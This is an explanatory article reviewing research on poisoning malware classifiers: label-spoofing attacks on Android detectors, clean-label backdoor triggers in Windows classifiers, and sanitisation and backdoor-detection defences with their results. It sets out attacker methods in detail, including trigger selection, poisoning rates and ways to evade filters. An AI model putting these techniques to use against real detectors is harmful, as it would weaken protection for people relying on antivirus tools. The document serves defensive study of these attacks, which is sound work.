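To measure the effect on models, Lan and colleagues used 20,329 malicious and 20,769 harmless apps from 2022 and 2023. They randomly split the apps ten times, each time using 80% (about 32,900) for training and the rest for testing. In this part of the study, they simulated the attack in the laboratory by changing the labels of randomly chosen harmless apps themselves, without uploading anything more.

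For each model they set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless apps, then measured the share of malware that it still detected. These are the average detection rates in percent at different poisoning rates:

| Features and model | No poison | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 60.1 | 56.9 | 48.1 | 23.4 |
| Drebin, boosted decision trees | 85.2 | 83.9 | 78.1 | 71.8 |
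| Drebin, neural network | 54.9 | 43.3 | 14.7 | 7.9 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0 | 56.4 | 53.0 | 40.8 |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 56.2 |

Lan and colleagues summarize their results as a 15% loss of performance from 1% poison at low false-positive rates, but none of the individual results matches that figure. At 1% poison, the neural network lost 11.6 percentage points and the other four models lost between one and four. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 apps, the neural network lost 20.4 points.

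The small losses are also hard to tell from chance. The test set contained roughly 4,000 harmless apps, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about four of them, and a few unusual apps can move the threshold far. The neural network's detection rate had a standard deviation of 13.5 points across the ten splits, which is more than it lost to 1% poisoning. When the researchers allowed 1% false positives, or about 40 apps, no model lost more than two points at that poisoning rate.

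Higher poisoning rates clearly damage some models. With 5% poison, the neural network detected fewer than 15% of malicious apps. The researchers also set each Drebin model to catch 95% of malware and measured how often it wrongly flagged harmless apps. The neural network's false alarm rate rose from 2.1% without poison to 6.9% with 5% poison, while the boosted trees' rate rose only from 0.6% to 1.0%.

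An earlier experiment with direct label flipping also found large differences between models. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023), in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, used a dataset of 216,352 Windows files and flipped 10% and then 20% of the training labels, both from malware to harmless and from harmless to malware. The accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell from 97.4% to 86.6% and then to 82.2%. One neural network's accuracy rose from 71.9% to 83.3% when 10% of the labels were flipped, which suggests that the model trained on clean labels was a poor baseline. Accuracy is also a less precise measure than the one Lan and colleagues used, because it does not show how a model performs at the low false-alarm rates vendors have to maintain.

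An availability attack of this kind would take many uploads. One percent of a collection the size of *MH-1M* is 13,400 apps, and the builder would have to pick up all of them. The simulation may also exaggerate the effect slightly, because it turned harmless apps already in the training set into poison. A real attacker could only add altered copies, leaving the correctly labelled originals in place.

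Lan and colleagues chose the apps at random, but a real attacker would not have to, and errors that follow a pattern tend to do more harm than scattered ones. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AndroTruth* with models that identify an app's malware family. They corrupted the same share of training labels in two ways, matching the rate at which Kaspersky's family names differed from those of human experts. One model identified 81% of test samples correctly when they picked the wrong families at random, but 54% when they copied Kaspersky's typical confusions between families. *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark of Android malware from 2013 to 2025, similarly warns that even a few errors can cut accuracy sharply if they are tied to an app's features.

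### False alarms for one chosen app

A rival or a censor might want a detector to flag one particular app. Lan and colleagues simulated this with TikTok. They generated variants of the app whose features differed slightly from the original's, labeled them all as malware and added them to the training data. The variants surround the real TikTok in feature space, so the model learns that apps in that small region are malicious. A real attacker would also have to add code to each copy to produce these differences, since the hidden file does not affect the features.

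Five variants were often enough, and five out of 32,900 gives the poisoning rate of about 0.015%. With the threshold set at 1% false positives, four of the five models flagged the genuine TikTok app in every run, and the neural network did so in 80% of runs. The detection rate for other malware stayed within about one percentage point of its normal level.

The attack was less reliable at the stricter threshold of 0.1%, because the model must be more confident before it raises an alarm. Five variants still worked in 90% of runs against MaMaDroid features and 80% against MalScan. Five variants never worked against the boosted trees, where it took 500 to get TikTok flagged in every run. The linear model did not flag it even with 1,000 variants. A vendor that tolerates very few false alarms is therefore better protected, but the amount of protection depends on the model.

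Lan and colleagues tested only one target and one training-set size, so it is unclear how the number of variants needed grows with the size of the collection. At a constant rate of 0.015%, poisoning *MH-1M* would take about 200 variants. It may take far fewer, because a larger collection does not necessarily contain more correctly labeled apps close to the target.

TikTok is also an unlikely victim in practice. Every Android app carries its developer's digital signature, which repacking destroys. The researchers point out that antivirus companies could keep lists of signatures they trust. Such lists, like the data on known files that VirusTotal collects from large software makers, would protect TikTok better than a small developer's app.

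### One attempt to clean the data

Lan and colleagues tested one defence, a data sanitisation method called Deep k-NN. It compares each training sample with the $k$ most similar samples and treats its label as suspect if it conflicts with theirs. They set $k$ to 3 and 11. They report how well the attacks worked after cleaning, but not the poison recall, which is the share of poisoned samples that the filter found.

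When 10% of the training data was poisoned to cause general damage, the filter's effect depended on the model. With 11 neighbours and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it raised the neural network's detection rate by 20 percentage points and lowered the boosted trees' rate by the same amount.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter was almost useless against the targeted attack with 100 variants. Four of the five models still flagged TikTok in every run, and the linear model did so in at least 90%. At 0.1%, the filter stopped the attack on some models, but they then missed much more malware. When the filter used 11 neighbours, the boosted trees no longer flagged TikTok, but their malware detection fell from 86.8% to 69.3%. With MalScan features, the attack success rate dropped from 100% to zero, but the model then detected at most about 15% of malware. Most of that loss came from the filter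 itself, which cut detection from 66.8% to 18.5% even on unpoisoned data.

The filter struggles because the variants lie so close together that a poisoned sample's nearest neighbours are mostly other poisoned samples with the same false label. In the smallest attack, however, there are only five variants, so at most four of a poisoned sample's 11 neighbours can be other variants, too few for a majority. The researchers did not test the filter in this case, and it may work better there than their results suggest.

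### Which models are exposed

The attack threatens models that people other than antivirus vendors train on the combined verdicts of antivirus engines. Lan and colleagues state that it does not target the learning inside the engines, and they do not assume that vendors retrain their main engines on public datasets or VirusTotal uploads. No one has shown that AndroVenom changes a commercial cloud detector, and the classifiers in the experiment resemble published academic ones more than any particular product.

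Much research nevertheless relies on those verdicts. Bai and colleagues compared eight earlier Android malware datasets and found that all took their family labels wholly or partly from antivirus products. A spoofed app in one collection can affect every model trained on it, and a second collection that uses the same VirusTotal reports would independently repeat the error.

The labels are unreliable even without an attacker. Bai and colleagues tested two tools that combine antivirus engines' verdicts into family names, checking the results against names from experts' written reports. Both tools gave the same wrong name for 25% of the samples that they both named. Classifiers trained on the better tool's labels named about 60% of test samples correctly, compared with about 97% for classifiers trained on the experts' labels. These errors are about which family a malicious app belongs to, not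 whether it is malicious, and some are only differences in naming. But they show that training labels can differ greatly from expert opinion even when the engines appear to agree. An attacker's false labels would be hard to notice among so many ordinary errors.

### Better votes, unpacked files and independent labels

The easiest change is to require more votes, but that would not separate spoofed apps from real malware. Bai and colleagues found that samples of RelayNFC, a genuine malware family, received 12 to 14 detections, about as many as the spoofed apps. A threshold of 15 would exclude all of those RelayNFC samples and most apps like the 160 in the VirusTotal test, but it would still admit the two case-study apps with 22 votes. *LAMDA* reports that higher thresholds drastically reduce the amount of malware in a dataset.

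Unpacking the app is more promising. A dataset builder could submit its parts separately and see which ones the engines flag. If they flag only a small resource file and none of the code, the app needs a closer look before anyone labels it malware. The builder can't ignore detections in resources, though, because real malware may keep harmful code outside the main program. About half of the malicious apps for which Bai and colleagues had records of runtime behaviour loaded additional code while running. A person or tool therefore has to check whether the app ever uses the flagged file.

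Lan and colleagues also suggest two defences, which they did not test. The first is to include resource files in the features. The model could then associate the malware label with the inserted file and would be less likely to associate it with the app's permissions and calls. The second is to look for apps that have nearly identical features but opposite labels. This should work well when the original app is already in the collection, but badly when the attacker chooses an obscure app that the builder has never collected.

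Records of where samples came from would help detect attacks that arrive in bulk. MITRE recommends keeping a detailed history of a dataset's sources and changes. McAfee's researchers recognised the 2020 uploads by their timing and shared compile time, which a builder who keeps only features and vote counts would not have.

Labels that do not depend on engines would remove this weakness, but they are scarce. Bai and colleagues collected 276 reports by security companies and independent analysts and obtained 8,172 labeled samples from almost ten years, fewer than one for every 160 apps in *MH-1M*. Expert reports are also slow, and more than a quarter of the samples had been on VirusTotal for over a year before they appeared in one. A model trained on such labels alone would miss much of the current malware. The labels are more practical as a test set, because a model that repeats the spoofed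 votes it learned from would be marked wrong. Bai and colleagues' collection contains no harmless apps, so a test set meant to catch false alarms of the kind AndroVenom causes would also need harmless apps whose labels someone had checked without relying on the engines.

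## Hidden triggers planted in Windows malware classifiers

AndroVenom gets engines to label a harmless app as malware. An attacker can also poison a classifier with files that the engines label correctly. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, were the first to try such clean-label backdoors on malware classifiers.

The attacker sets a few measurable properties of harmless programs to chosen values, which together form the trigger. The attacker then uploads the programs to places where vendors collect files, and antivirus engines correctly label them harmless. After a vendor trains on these programs, malware with the same values gets past the classifier. One trigger can protect many kinds of malware, though a later attack, Jigsaw Puzzle, protects only families the attacker chooses.

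Severi and colleagues tested this in the laboratory on classifiers they trained themselves, a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees built with the LightGBM software. These resembled the models that security products use to judge a program before it runs, but were not part of any commercial or cloud service. The data came from EMBER, a public dataset that describes each of 1.1 million Windows programs with 2,351 numbers. Its training set has 600,000 labeled programs, half of them malicious, so a poisoning rate of 1% means 6,000 files.

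### Choosing features with SHAP values

A good trigger uses features that have a strong effect on the classifier's verdict. To find them, Severi and colleagues used SHAP values, which divide a verdict among the features that produced it. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For a file $x$,

$$\text{score}(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j} \phi_j$$

where $\phi_0$ is the model's average score and $\phi_j$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$. A positive SHAP value pushes the verdict towards malware and a negative one towards harmless.

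Suppose a classifier considers only whether a program's code is compressed and whether the program has complete version information. Its average score is 0, and a score above 0 means malware. For one program, the compressed code alone would raise the score to 3, the version information alone would lower it to −1, and both together give 1. The compressed code adds 3 if it is considered first and 2 if it is considered second, because the score then rises from −1 to 1. Its SHAP value is the average of these, 2.5. The version information contributes −1 or −2, so its SHAP value is −1.5. The two SHAP values add up to the score of 1.

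The attacker calculates SHAP values for many files and adds them up for each feature. Adding them without their signs shows which features matter most in either direction, so a feature that contributes 2 in one file and −2 in another has a total of 4. With the signs kept, that feature's total is 0, and the totals instead show which features consistently point to harmless software.

### Rare values and common values

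The attacker must also choose a value for each feature. Suppose two harmless and two malicious programs in the training set have a certain value, and the attacker adds 6,000 harmless programs with the same value. Nearly every program with that value is now harmless, so the model can treat it as close to proof that a program is harmless. If instead 30,000 harmless and 60,000 malicious programs already have the value, the attacker's 6,000 files raise the harmless share only from 33% to 37.5%. A model that treated the value as proof of harmlessness would then misclassify 60,000 malicious programs in its training data.

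Rare values give the model a strong signal, but they also make the poisoned files stand out, because thousands of them share a value that almost no other file has.

Severi and colleagues compared three ways of choosing feature values for the trigger. One chose the rarest values in the data. Another chose fairly common values that had little influence on the classifier's verdict, so that little would counteract the poison. Both chose each feature's value separately, and after three or four features no real program had the same combination.

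The third method, called Combined, chooses values that already occur together in harmless programs. It starts with a feature and a common value that point strongly to harmless software. It then discards every program without that value and looks for the next pair among the rest. Hundreds or thousands of real programs could share as many as 32 of the resulting values, so the poisoned files were not unusual in having them.

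### What the attacker needs to know

When the attacker had full knowledge of the decision trees and their training data, a 1% poisoning rate with an eight-feature trigger let through 97% of the malware that a clean model had caught. A rate of 0.25% still let through 69%. Accuracy on files without the trigger stayed at about 98.6%.

The attack weakened when the researchers took away some of the attacker's knowledge or allowed only changes that an attacker could make to a real file. These are the results for the decision trees at 1% poison:

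| Attacker's access | Features the attacker can set | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model and all training data | 2,351 | 97% |
| All training data, but not the model | 2,351 | about 82% |
| Model's answers to queries | 17 | 55% |
| All training data, but not the model | 17 | 45% |
| A fifth of the training data, but not the model | 17 | about 11% |

An attacker without access to the model trained a substitute and calculated SHAP values from it. The rows are not strictly comparable because the trigger's size and the method of choosing values also varied. The attacker in the last row used the Combined method and poisoned 4% of the data, achieving a success rate of about 40%. In every row, the attacker knows which features the classifier uses, a limitation that Severi and colleagues acknowledge.

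The neural network was harder to backdoor and required larger triggers. With the Combined method, a 32-feature trigger let through about 95% of malware, though some of it would probably have got through without poisoning. Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, repeated the method on their own neural network and found that a 16-feature trigger got about 81% of malware past an unpoisoned model. The trigger consists of properties typical of harmless software, so adding it to malware can help the malware evade detection even without poisoning. The attack success rate for triggers of this kind therefore overstates the effect of the poisoned training data.

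### Triggers in files that still run

The drop to 17 features in the table comes from the structure of Windows programs. Most EMBER features are the output of hash functions, which turn text and other content into numbers that are very hard to control. Only 35 features were directly editable, and because some of those depended on each other, the researchers' tool could set only 17 on arbitrary programs.

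Severi and colleagues tried to add the trigger for the decision trees to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs, then ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does. They succeeded with 75 of the harmless programs, all of which still appeared harmless. The ESET and Norton antivirus engines did not change their verdicts on harmless files either. Only 47 of the malicious programs still behaved maliciously with the trigger added. Most failures occurred because a program was already larger than the size the trigger required.

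The success rates above come from changing rows of numbers, so they don't account for malware that the trigger breaks. This matters less for an attacker who writes new malware with the trigger in mind. Tian and colleagues also avoided most of the damage by choosing a trigger that didn't require a particular file size. In their sandbox test, 88 of 100 harmless and 81 of 100 malicious programs kept their original behaviour.

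### Three ways to search for the poison

Data sanitisation means finding and removing the poisoned files before training. Severi and colleagues tried three methods, each based on a different idea of how poisoned files differ from clean ones.

Isolation Forest identifies samples that are easy to separate from the rest by repeatedly picking a feature at random and splitting the data at a random value. An ordinary program takes many splits to isolate because it has many near neighbours, while a program with unusual values takes only a few, so the algorithm marks it as suspicious.

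The spectral signature method looks for a direction in which the poison pulls away from the other data. It subtracts the average $\mu$ from every sample $x_i$ and finds the direction $v$ along which the samples vary most. Each sample's score is

$$s_i = \big((x_i - \mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

and the defender removes the samples with the highest scores. Severi and colleagues removed the top 15%. The method fails if ordinary differences between programs are larger than those the trigger causes.

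Clustering relies on poisoned files being similar to each other. The researchers used the HDBSCAN algorithm to find dense groups of harmless-labeled programs, then removed files with a probability that depended on how tightly packed their group was. But legitimate software also forms dense groups, for example when programs share a compiler or installer.

The table gives the results for the decision trees, with 6,000 poisoned files and a trigger limited to the 17 editable features:

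| Method | Rare values: poison found | Rare values: harmless files removed | Combined: poison found | Combined: harmless files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 204 | 8,927 |
| Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 328 | 45,000 |
| Clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 | 1,607 | 115,282 |

Isolation Forest was by far the best method against rare values. After it removed the poison, the retrained model caught 99% of malware with the trigger. Clustering found more of the Combined poison than the other methods, but it also discarded more than a third of the harmless training files. A vendor could hardly accept that loss, because the variety of harmless software in the training data keeps false alarms down.

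Isolation Forest's success also depended on the assumption that the defender knew the attacker would use influential features, and so searched only the 32 most important ones. When the researchers applied the same algorithm to all features, it found about 1% of the poison.

Combined poison was hard to find, but in these runs it let through only 17% of malware, compared with 41% for rare values. At the time, attackers seemed to have to choose between a strong backdoor and a well-hidden one. Later researchers reduced this trade-off by choosing more carefully which harmless files to poison.

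### Thirty unusual files

Severi and colleagues picked the harmless files at random. Tian and colleagues argue that most such files are ineffective as poison, because a classifier can label a typical harmless program correctly from its ordinary features without learning the trigger. An unusual harmless program looks suspicious on those features, so the classifier will mislabel it unless it learns to associate something else, such as the trigger, with harmless files.

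To find unusual programs, they measured how poorly each harmless file fitted the harmless class and chose the ones that fitted worse than about 99% of the others. They then gave these files trigger values from the parts of each feature's range that contained the least data.

Thirty poisoned files, or 0.01% of the harmless class, were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a neural network trained on EMBER. Even when the attacker used separate data and could edit only 16 features, the poisoned model caught only 0.018% of malware with the trigger. In another test, a single poisoned file was enough to plant a trigger.

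One likely explanation for these extreme results is that rare values are often very large, so a small change in a neural network's parameters can have a big effect on the score. Decision trees, by contrast, only check whether a value is above or below a threshold. Tian and colleagues found that their backdoor transferred poorly to LightGBM, which uses decision trees, even with thousands of poisoned files.

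Adding more poisoned files can also weaken an attack. In one of Severi and colleagues' tests on the neural network, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 46% as the number of poisoned files rose from 3,000 to 12,000. Tian and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added typical harmless files, but the effect was much weaker with unusual ones. A low poisoning rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is safe.

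Isolation Forest did not stop the 30-file attack. It had found all 6,000 rare-value files in the earlier study, but 30 files barely stand out in a training set of this size.

### Strength against concealment

In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the trigger's values from the effect of the files that carry it. They kept the trigger's features fixed and compared eight ways of choosing the values. They also compared planting the trigger in random harmless files with planting it in harmless files that resembled malware. The experiments used LightGBM, a poisoning rate of 1%, and training files from two editions of EMBER (120,000 from 2018 and 208,000 from 2024).

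The table shows four of the eight methods. The recall columns show Isolation Forest's poison recall when the attacker used malware-like files. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Trigger values | Success 2018, random files | Success 2018, malware-like files | Recall 2018 | Success 2024, random files | Success 2024, malware-like files | Recall 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
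| Rare | 77.7 | 97.9 | 100 | 15.7 | 99.1 | 100 |
| Co-occurring, typical of harmless files | 46.9 | 86.9 | 0 | 7.2 | 72.3 | 2.6 |
| Co-occurring, little influence on verdict | 28.8 | 79.3 | 1.1 | 11.4 | 98.9 | 10.3 |
| High end of the usual range | 45.6 | 93.7 | 6.3 | 9.7 | 92.7 | 29.1 |

The second row is Severi and colleagues' Combined method. On the 2018 data, it let through 87% of malware, and Isolation Forest found none of the poison. The third row is a new method. On the 2024 data, it was almost as strong as rare values, but the filter found only a tenth of its files. Clean accuracy stayed near 98% on the 2018 data and slightly above that on the 2024 data.

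The choice of files made a large difference on the newer data. With random files, seven of the eight methods had success rates between about 7% and 17%, and the eighth was below 3%. With malware-like files, every method reached at least 67%. An attacker who only downloaded popular programs and added a trigger would therefore have had little success against this classifier. To find suitable files, an attacker must know the classifier's features and have a large collection to choose from.

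Each average comes from only three runs, and some of the results vary widely. The third method's 79% on the 2018 data has a standard deviation of 19 points, and the Combined method's 72% on the 2024 data has one of almost 18. The exact ranking of the quieter methods is therefore uncertain, but the gap in poison recall between them and the rare values is too large to be chance.

Utomo and colleagues limited the triggers to features that an attacker could plausibly edit, 17 in one dataset and 19 in the other, but did not modify any real programs. They did not check whether engines would still label the malware-like files harmless. They measured attack success rates before cleaning, so poison recall alone does not show how many attacks would survive cleaning. In Severi and colleagues' test, clustering found 64% of the rare-value poison, but the remaining files let 26% of malware through.

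A different cleaning method might also do better, since the low recall in the table is partly due to the choice of filter. Utomo and colleagues' clustering detected between 27% and 44% of the poison from the last two methods in the table, more than Isolation Forest did, while spectral signatures detected less than 10%.

### Making harmless files look like malware

An attacker who can't find enough harmless programs that look like malware may be able to make them. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ordinary harmless program and adds bytes that don't affect how it runs. It repeatedly queries the detector and keeps the changes that raise the program's malware score. This is the reverse of evasion, which makes malware look harmless. The attacker puts the trigger in a separate part of the file and uses the most suspicious-looking files first.

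The researchers attacked MalConv and MalConvGCG, two neural networks that read a program's raw bytes instead of a prepared list of features. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know any features, but must be able to see the detector's scores. Both models had already been trained on EMBER, and the researchers trained them further on 32,000 programs in a laboratory test that resembles a vendor's regular update.

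With a trigger alone and a 1% poisoning rate, the attack got 5% of malware past MalConv. When the researchers first made the files look malicious, the success rate rose to 65% or 73%, depending on where they inserted the extra bytes. Xin and colleagues state in a summary that RAMP exceeds 90% in this setting, but the 65% and 73% figures are averages over five runs, which varied by about 20 points. On MalConvGCG, the rate rose only from 10% to 14%. With a better trigger from earlier research, adding RAMP raised it from 65% to nearly 100%.

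The attack would fail if the poisoned files looked enough like malware to lose their harmless labels. To test this risk, Xin and colleagues submitted 200 poisoned programs to the live VirusTotal service. The programs averaged about 0.5 detections each, and only 1% received five or more. The added bytes had fooled the target model, but most commercial engines didn't flag the programs. When the researchers instead started with bytes from real malware, 97% of the files received at least five detections.

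This supports the labeling step of the attack on a real service, but no vendor is known to have trained on such files. Xin and colleagues checked that the poisoned programs were still valid Windows files but did not run them, so their evidence that the programs still work is weaker than that from the sandbox tests in the earlier studies.

Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for poison during training. It assumes that a model learns poisoned samples unusually quickly, and sets aside those with a suspiciously low training loss. In tests against RAMP, whose poisoned files are designed to be hard to learn, it found none of the 320 poisoned files on MalConv and eight on MalConvGCG. It also reduced accuracy on clean files from about 99% to 56% for MalConv and 50% for MalConvGCG, the latter no better than guessing. Fine-Pruning, which repairs a trained model, lowered the attack success rate by only about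 seven percentage points.

### Newer cleaning methods

In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024), Severi and other colleagues later developed a cleaning method based on clustering and tested it on EMBER malware and network traffic.

Instead of searching for poisoned files, Tian and colleagues limited extreme feature values and merged rare values with their neighbours, leaving attackers few empty regions in which to place a trigger. On EMBER, small numbers of poisoned files no longer created a backdoor, even when the attacker knew about the defence. Clean accuracy was still 99.2%, but false alarms rose from about 0.5% to 0.7% of harmless programs, which is a serious drawback at the scale of a commercial service. An attacker who poisoned more than 2,000 files could still get most malware past the neural network.

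Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start from a few samples that an expert has checked. Most cleaning methods of this kind require hundreds or thousands of samples known to be clean. SAGE used 22, of which 20 were clean and two were confirmed poison. A neural network turns each sample into a list of numbers, and SAGE then estimates the probability that an unchecked sample $i$ is poisoned:

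$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(i,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(i,j)}}$$

Here $j$ runs over the checked samples, $g_j$ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean, and $\text{sim}(i,j)$ measures how similar two samples are. $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches count. Suppose $\tau$ is 13 and a new sample has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned samples and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones. The formula gives 83%, and SAGE removes the sample because the result is at least 50%. If the new sample were equally similar to all 22, the result would be 9% and SAGE would keep it.

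Han and colleagues tested SAGE only on images. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images, SAGE found on average at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in targeted attacks that used no trigger. It removed fewer than 1,000 images, though between a third and a half of those were clean. Deep k-NN, the filter that did little against the targeted AndroVenom attack, found between 19 and 219 of the 500.

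SAGE was less effective against backdoors. It cut the success rate of one attack from 91% to 13%, but three others still succeeded 27% to 46% of the time, down from about 90% or more. On a larger image collection, it found about half of the poison in a targeted attack.

Applying SAGE to malware would require a way to measure similarity between programs, because the network in these tests was trained on photographs. Han and colleagues say that data other than images needs separate evaluation. The method also assumes that poisoned samples resemble each other. This is plausible for files that share rare values, but less so for Combined triggers, which copy patterns from real software.

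The vendor would also need two confirmed poisoned files to start from. These are hard to recognise because they are working, harmless programs with correct labels. The best chance of finding them may come after an attack, when analysts have caught malware that the classifier missed and can search the training data for harmless files with the same unusual properties.

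## Searching a finished malware classifier for a backdoor

Data sanitisation can miss poisoned samples, and a company that buys or downloads a classifier may have only the finished model, not its training data. Testing the model on clean data will not reveal a backdoor, but the defender can examine its parameters or give it inputs designed to provoke unusual answers. Researchers have tried this in the laboratory on malware classifiers they trained themselves, which resemble the models in cloud security products but did not run in a cloud service.

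### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for finding backdoors in image classifiers, has the defender search, for each class, for the smallest change that moves all kinds of inputs into it. In a backdoored model, a small change is enough to move any input into the attacker's chosen class, while a clean model should require a larger one.

Many malware classifiers use features that are either 1 (present in the file) or 0 (absent). For these, the change is a list of features to switch on, and the search solves

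$$\min_{m}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i + m),\, y_t\big) + \lambda \sum_j m_j$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if the list contains feature $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $\odot$ multiplies two rows of numbers entry by entry. The first term is small when the altered files $x_i$ all receive the class $y_t$. The second term penalises long lists. If one class needs a much shorter list than the others, Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor, and the list is an estimate of the trigger.

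This comparison works poorly for malware. An image classifier with ten classes gives the defender nine other lists to compare with a suspicious one, but a malware classifier usually has only two classes, which leaves one other list. Clean models can also have short lists. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes "natural" trojans, shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data and that an attacker can exploit like a planted trigger. The report, which covers a research programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, still calls trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially on larger models.

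### Training a second classifier to recognise backdoors

MNTD trains a "meta-classifier" to tell backdoored models from clean ones by their outputs, instead of searching for a particular trigger. The defender first trains thousands of small "shadow" models, plants random backdoors in half of them, and gives all of them the same inputs. The meta-classifier learns from their outputs. The defender then gives the suspicious model the same inputs, and the meta-classifier uses the outputs to judge whether the model has a backdoor. An optional step, query tuning, adjusts the inputs during training so that the outputs of clean and backdoored models differ more.

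*Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested MNTD on the Combined attack, the best hidden of the backdoors that Severi and colleagues had planted in Windows malware classifiers. The meta-classifier, built using 4,608 shadow models, reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.919 on a test set of 128 clean and 128 backdoored models.

The AUC measures how well a detector ranks models by suspicion. If $s(b)$ and $s(c)$ are its scores for a backdoored model $b$ and a clean model $c$, then, ignoring ties,

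$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_b\, n_c}\sum_{b}\sum_{c} \mathbf{1}\big[s(b) > s(c)\big]$$

The AUC (area under the curve) is the share of pairs, each made up of one backdoored and one clean model, in which the backdoored model gets the higher score. With 128 models of each kind there are 16,384 pairs, so an AUC of 0.919 means the detector ranked about 15,060 of them correctly. Guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The curve plots the share of backdoored models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged, as the defender varies the score above which a model is flagged.

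MNTD's AUC of 0.919 shows that the Combined backdoor changes the model in a detectable way, even though sanitisation methods had found little of its poison. But the AUC does not show how many false alarms a vendor would have to accept. If the detector flags 10% of clean models, a vendor that retrains every week will delay about five good releases a year. The test conditions also favoured the detector, because the attacker had poisoned 4% of the training data and the researchers had given MNTD the list of 35 features an attacker could edit. Without query tuning, the AUC fell to 0.800.

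A backdoor detector can learn from a model's parameters instead of its answers. One team in the IARPA programme took models known to be clean or backdoored, calculated statistics such as the average and spread of each layer's parameters, and trained a classifier on these statistics. Reese and colleagues report AUCs of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 in three rounds on malware classifiers. In the third round, the detector's cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by always answering "50%". Such methods need similar models already known to be clean or backdoored, and they work less well on large networks, where a backdoor's changes are spread over many parameters.

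### A backdoor for one author's malware

MNTD's success led Yang and colleagues to design a backdoor that would be harder to recognise. They reasoned that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's malware but their own. In their attack, Jigsaw Puzzle, the trigger is meant to work only when combined with features that the author's programs already share. The classifier labels a program from the chosen family harmless if it contains the trigger, but should still label other malware with the same trigger malicious. The attacker again uses clean-label poisoning, planting the trigger in harmless apps.

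The researchers used 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, of which 134,759 were harmless and 14,775 were malware from 400 families. They labeled an app harmless if no VirusTotal engine flagged it and malicious if at least four did. The target was a neural network with 10,000 features, trained on two thirds of the apps, so a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 100 apps.

The attack worked on all ten malware families tested. With the trigger, 74% to 98% of the chosen family's malware got through. The trigger also let through 9% to 66% of other malware, so the backdoor was often less selective than intended. The network's performance on ordinary files barely changed.

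An attacker with only a tenth of the training data still got 95% of the Mobisec malware family past the network, but only 49% of the Tencentprotect family. Even when the training data included two thirds of a family's samples, correctly labeled as malicious, at least 88% of the malware in each of the three families tested still got through.

### Why a narrower backdoor is harder to find

A universal backdoor changes the model's classification of almost any malicious file that contains the trigger, so its effect can be detected with many different files. A selective backdoor takes effect only when a file contains both the trigger and the traits of the protected family. The defender knows neither, and the family may be tiny, like Mobisec, which had 48 samples in the whole collection. MNTD is at a further disadvantage because it learns from shadow models that contain universal backdoors, which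 trains it to detect broad effects.

For comparison, the researchers planted a universal backdoor in the same Android classifier. The table gives each detector's AUC against each attack, using MNTD with query tuning. STRIP, the other detector, examines incoming files rather than the model. It mixes a file's features with those of many clean files and checks whether the verdict stays the same, because a strong trigger should determine the verdict in every mixture.

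| Detector | Universal backdoor | Mobisec | Leadbolt | Tencentprotect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | 0.960 | 0.518 | 0.545 | 0.533 |
| STRIP | 0.801 | 0.486 | 0.396 | 0.472 |

Against Jigsaw Puzzle, MNTD was barely better than guessing and STRIP was worse. At a setting that wrongly flagged 15% of clean inputs, STRIP missed about a third of inputs with the universal trigger and nearly 90% of those with a selective one.

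Neural Cleanse could not separate clean from poisoned models either. The lists of features it found for making files look harmless had 21 features for the clean models and 20, 22 and 28 for the poisoned ones. The lists for the clean models worked more than 99% of the time, which shows that a combination of ordinary features can easily imitate a backdoor.

Activation Clustering, the fourth defence, uses the model to search the training data. It divides the files in each class into two groups by how they activate the network's last hidden layer, and flags the class as possibly poisoned if one group is much smaller than the other. It flagged the harmless class in two of the three poisoned models, but also in two of the three clean ones. It flagged the malicious class in every model, although that class contained no poison.

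Narrowness probably does not explain the whole difference. The backdoor for the Cussul family also let through 66% of other malware, yet it still evaded MNTD. The comparison also made the universal backdoor easier for MNTD to detect, because the triggers used in training and the real trigger were both made from the features most typical of harmless apps. For Jigsaw Puzzle, the training triggers were drawn from all 10,000 features. A fairer test would have hidden both triggers equally well and varied only how much malware they protected.

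### Putting the trigger into working apps

These results came from changing rows of numbers. To put the trigger into real software, Yang and colleagues collected code from harmless apps, choosing pieces that would each switch on a wanted feature. They found suitable code for 2,171 of the 10,000 features. Real code usually switches on other features too, which can weaken the trigger or make it easier to notice.

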